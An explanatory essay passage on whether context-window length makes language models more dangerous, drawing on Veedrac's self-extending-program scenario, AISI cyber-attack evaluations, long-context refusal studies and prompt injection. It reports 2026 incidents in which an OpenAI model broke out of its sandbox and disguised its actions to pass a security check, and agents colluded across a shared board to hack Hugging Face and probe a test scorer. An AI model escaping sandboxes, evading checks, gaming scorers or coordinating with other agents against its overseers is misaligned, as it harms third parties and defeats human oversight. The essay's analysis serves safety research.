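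No single request needs a long prompt. The window stays small throughout, and the weights don't change. The database holds the memory, and the text passed from one request to the next contains the plan. In Cui and colleagues' terms, the model has written a context manager with an outside store, which in theory gives the system unlimited memory.

The user in the story reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac argues that writing the program required only the knowledge that programs can call language models and the judgment that this would be an effective way to get paperclips, not a hidden motive.

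The later steps are the weakest part of the scenario, because generated code often fails and each program depends on earlier ones. According to the essay, only one branch has to succeed. If a branch needs ten steps to go right and each has a 50 percent chance, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. With a thousand branches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 62 percent. But this assumes that the branches fail independently. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and if they all fail at the same step, running a thousand branches is no more likely to succeed than running one.

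### Objections to the essay, and what agents do now

One objection is that training wouldn't teach a model to save notes or spread a plan over several outputs, because learning to predict ordinary text rewards neither. Training would even discourage repeating old passages to keep them in the window, since real documents rarely do this. The essay's description of the model already includes this point. In its story, the program does the saving, so the model doesn't need to have learned the habit.

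The objection is also much weaker now than in 2022, because developers now train models to work this way. In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it had trained to continue a single task across several context windows using compaction. Training on long tasks with tools rewards a model for finishing them, and so for taking notes that help it finish.

Critics have also questioned the essay's separation of optimisation from agency. Optimisation here means finding answers that score well by some measure, and agency means pursuing a goal through action. Some critics hold that the two can't be separated under any reasonable definition. Others say that agency is coherent optimisation, in which case the story is about a weak agent that stumbles on a stronger one. A line of best fit on a chart supports the distinction, because it is the best answer to a question but doesn't pursue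 anything. The dispute matters little for the question of window size, because on either view the finished system of programs pursues a goal over many steps despite the model's short window.

Most steps in the story have become ordinary features of agents:

| Step in the essay | Equivalent in current agents |
|---|---|
| The model answers with a program | Coding agents write programs and commands all the time |
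| Someone runs the program | The harness runs it, sometimes after asking the user |
| The program calls the model again | A main agent sends questions to helper models |
| The program saves results in a database | The agent keeps notes, files and memory folders |
| One program coordinates the others | A main agent divides the work and collects reports |

These products don't normally keep rebuilding themselves without anyone's permission, as the system does in the essay's final stage. But a developer needs only an afternoon to add memory to a model with a short context window, so a short window is a poor guarantee of safety.

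A longer window could still make a model more dangerous by giving it more useful material to work with, supporting longer sequences of actions, changing how its safety training works, or letting in more text from people who want to misuse it.

### More material in view

Suppose a criminal has stolen 2,000 emails from a company, averaging 150 tokens each. A model with a million-token window can read all 300,000 tokens at once, and may notice that a remark in one email explains a payment in another. A model with an 8,000-token window would have to read the emails in about 40 batches and rely on its notes to make the connection. A fraud investigator with the same emails would benefit just as much from the larger window.

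This is a plausible reason to expect more harm from a longer window, but the evidence is indirect and mostly concerns the harness. With a harness like the one tested in Recursive Language Models, a criminal could work through an archive many times larger than the window. The large window would help most when a search wouldn't find the important connection, or when the criminal lacks the skill to build the harness.

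### Longer runs in simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

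A later version of Mythos Preview did better. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the same network and 3 of 10 on a second one, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, according to AISI figures quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

Each attempt on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens, about a hundred times the context window of a leading model. In the first Mythos evaluation, models kept making progress as the token budget grew, and AISI expected further gains beyond 100 million.

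An agent with a budget of 100 million tokens may read much less than that in new text. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) defines such budgets as covering all input, output and reasoning tokens. An agent resends its context with every call, so if repeated input counts each time, most of the budget goes on text the model has already read.

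Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context. An agent that never shortens its context processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on. After k steps, the total is

1,000 × k(k + 1)/2

The total number of tokens processed reaches 100 million after about 446 steps, when the context is 446,000 tokens long. If the harness instead summarises the context down to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 130,000, the average context is about 70,000 tokens and the same budget allows about 1,400 steps. Under a fixed budget, an agent that uses more of its window therefore gets fewer steps. The extra steps gained by summarising may or may not make up for the details lost.

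McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens in their main tests, which covered programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Two of the models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, accept about a million tokens, so most of their windows stayed empty. The paper also analyses results from AISI's cyber tests, which used a very similar setup. All ten models tested on 71 short hacking exercises were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and the later version of Mythos Preview at a high one.

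AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* comes closest to separating the window from the total budget. For budgets of 50 million tokens, the institute used compaction so that models could keep track of more history "within a fixed context window". About 8 percent of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 percentage points per doubling.

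A test with a low token limit could therefore badly underestimate how dangerous a model is. Even at the limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60.

A larger token budget helps with some tasks more than others. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from a typical published budget to their own limit added almost 12 percentage points on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but only 0.3 points on a test of software repairs, which people already run with large budgets. A test of medical answers also gained almost nothing. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, the extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Hacking is this kind of task, because an attempt to get into a system usually either works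 or doesn't.

How much a higher token limit helps depends on the model, which is consistent with the evidence on planning. AISI notes that recent models gain disproportionately from higher limits. Older models tended to lose track of their progress or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly led to more failed steps.

All these results concern total tokens, with a harness that manages the context. They show that recent models can make progress on long attacks even when the window can't hold the whole run. Nobody tested the same model on the same attack with two different window sizes, so the results don't rule out an effect of window size. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against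 well-defended ones.

### Agents that kept going

An agent that keeps trying has more opportunities to do something its user doesn't want. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited use within the company, the model did things that OpenAI's safety tests hadn't covered.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked for results on a public website, and the model followed those. Its isolated environment was supposed to block this kind of access, but after about an hour of trying, the model found a weakness in it and published the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

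In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check stopped its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing to get past it. OpenAI concludes that each step in a run can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

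OpenAI blames the model's persistence and doesn't mention the size of its window. But it also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember made them behave as intended for longer. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the instructions had dropped out of the context or were still there but no longer affected what the model did. If they had dropped out, a longer window could make an agent safer by keeping them in context.

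A longer window might also help with oversight. If a language model monitors a run of two million tokens and its own window is much smaller, it has to judge the run from parts and summaries, and may miss steps that are harmful only in combination.

The larger incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined it for METR with OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them began to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within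 about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The agents' shared message board served as a memory outside any single window. Assuming 200 tokens per message or file, the whole board would have come to 14 million tokens, far more than a leading model accepts, but no agent had to read all of it. About ten hours after the board began, its founder sent a newcomer with the same task a dossier of its research so far. The newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found 9 that had received work traceable to the newcomer.

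This resembles the fifth step in Veedrac's story, where a shared record turns scattered attempts into an organised effort. But OpenAI started all these agents itself, whereas the programs in the story multiply on their own. Some of the agents also ran on a model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, while the model in the story has no aims that last beyond a single answer.

The number of messages is not evidence of how window size affected the agents. Agents with larger windows could have followed more of the discussion at once, but agents with smaller ones could still have read short assignments and reports. The clearer failures were in the test environment, which let the agents communicate and reach an outside company. Text length was also a problem for the investigators, who had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe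 as often unreliable.

### Refusals when the context is long

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. If much of that training uses short prompts, refusals may work less well in long ones. Lu, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *LongSafety* (2025) with 1,543 cases. Each pairs an instruction likely to draw an unsafe answer with one or more documents on a sensitive subject, averaging 5,424 words. They gave 16 models the instruction with and without the documents, and another model judged the answers. All 16 models did worse with the documents.

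The comparison exaggerates the difference. With the documents, each model answered twice, once with the instruction at the beginning and once with it at the end, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. Without the documents, it answered only once. If the documents made no difference and the two answers were independent, a model with a safety rate of p without the documents would score p² with them. The third column of the table gives p².

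| Model | Safe without documents | Expected from the scoring rule alone | Safe with documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 59.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |

A model's two answers to the same instruction are unlikely to be fully independent, so the scoring rule probably explains less than the third column suggests. It could still explain much of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it can't explain the collapse of Llama 3.1 8B.

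These documents aren't long by current standards. At the usual rate for English, 5,424 words are about 7,200 tokens, which would have fitted into the 8,192-token window of the first GPT-4. Their subject also seems to matter more than their length for some models. Lu and colleagues replaced the documents with random words or with texts on another subject, and the four models they tried this on were least safe with the relevant documents. When they varied the length of the relevant text, GPT-4o's safety rate fell sharply between no text and 500 words, which GPT-3's window could have held, and then hardly changed up to more than 8,000 words. The Llama models kept getting less safe as the text got longer.

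Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested agents with much longer contexts. They used harmful tasks that require several tool calls, such as spreading disinformation, and similar harmless tasks. The tools were simulated, so the agents' actions had no effect outside the test. The researchers chose the easiest version of the tasks, with detailed instructions, and padded most of the models' contexts with up to 200,000 tokens. The table gives the results for random padding placed after the task.

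| Model | Window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance |
|---|---:|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell by half on harmless tasks and by two thirds on harmful ones |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero on harmless tasks |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 points on harmless tasks |
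| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Fell slightly on harmful tasks |

The paper reports that Grok refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but it gives two figures for the refusal rate. The rate is about 10 percent in the abstract and about 40 percent, half the original rate, in the results section.

Better safety explains at most part of GPT-4.1 nano's lower score on harmful tasks, because the model also became less competent at both harmful and harmless tasks. Its score on harmful tasks fell to a third of the original. The share of these tasks it didn't refuse fell from 95 to 60 percent, so if a refused task scores zero, refusals alone would have reduced the score only to 60/95, or 63 percent, of the original. Performance on the tasks it attempted must therefore have dropped to about 0.33/0.63, or 53 percent, of what it was, almost the same as the drop on harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues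 also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but at 200,000 tokens it couldn't complete even the harmless tasks. A more dangerous case would be a context long enough to weaken refusals but short enough for the model to work well. DeepSeek-V3.1 may have shown a mild form of this. Its scores on harmful tasks rose somewhat with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, possibly because it refused slightly less often.

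Some agents also refused only after making one or more tool calls, and for Grok 4 Fast the share of such refusals grew with context length. Before refusing, an agent may have collected private information or sent a message.

This experiment varied the amount of text in the context while keeping each model's window fixed. Grok had the largest window and broke down most completely, so a large published window did not indicate stable behaviour. The padding was mostly unlike an agent's real history, and Hadeliya and colleagues reached the models through services that may have added their own filters. Performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. Researchers have also used very long prompts to weaken models' safety training, and the window does limit that method because the prompt has to fit inside it.

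Ordinary conversations can also cause problems. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, it said, ChatGPT might correctly refer a user who mentions suicidal intent to a helpline at first, but after many messages give an answer that went against its safeguards. OpenAI published the statement as the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide were suing the company.

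OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month and began sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which it considered more reliable in such cases. In October 2025 it estimated that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended more than 95 percent of the time in a set of difficult long conversations that the company had selected.

A shorter window might not have prevented these failures. A conversation of 500 messages at 100 tokens each takes up 50,000 tokens. With a window of 8,000 tokens, the chat program would have had to drop or summarise most of it, perhaps including the message in which the user first mentioned suicide. Less of the old conversation would then have skewed the model's replies, but the model might also have lacked a sign that the user was at risk.

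### More untrusted text

An agent that reads web pages, emails and files takes in text from people its user doesn't know. The model receives this text and the user's instructions in the same context, and may follow a command someone has hidden in a web page. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A longer window can hold more of this text, but the risk depends more on how much the agent reads in total.

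Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains a hidden command, which may be a single sentence and so fit into any window. An agent that reads 100 pages has about a 1 percent chance of encountering at least one such command. If it reads 5,000 pages over a long run, the chance is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 percent, even if its harness keeps only a few pages in the context at a time.

A longer window may keep a hostile command in context for hundreds of steps after the agent reads it, where a smaller window would soon have lost it. Compaction isn't a dependable defence, because the summary might repeat the command as if it were part of the user's request. But a longer window also keeps the user's original instructions in context, so the model can compare the command with them.

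The 2026 incidents show how easily agents act on text from other sources, even when no one has planned an attack. OpenAI's long-running model followed the contest's published instructions instead of its user's. On the message board, agents accepted assignments from other agents that had no authority over them. OpenAI soon withdrew the result that its model had published without permission, but several contestants had already used it, including Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. That did no harm, but it shows that one agent's output can reach another company's agent through a public website.

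In a related test, Hadeliya and colleagues used other tasks as padding and told the model to ignore them. GPT-4.1 nano did worse with this padding than with fiction, encyclopedia articles or random tokens. So text that looks like instructions can hurt a model's performance more than other text of the same length. But the experiment measured how well the model completed its own task, not how often it carried out someone else's. In the incidents, the agents' permissions and the sources they could read mattered more clearly than the size of their context windows.

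### Window size in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to tell companies that build on it the maximum size of its inputs and outputs. Annex XII gives the length of the context window as an example. The Act separately presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing such a risk, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of weights, the amount of training data, the results of capability tests and the number of users. The length of the context window isn't among the listed criteria, so it would count mainly if it improved a model's results in those tests.
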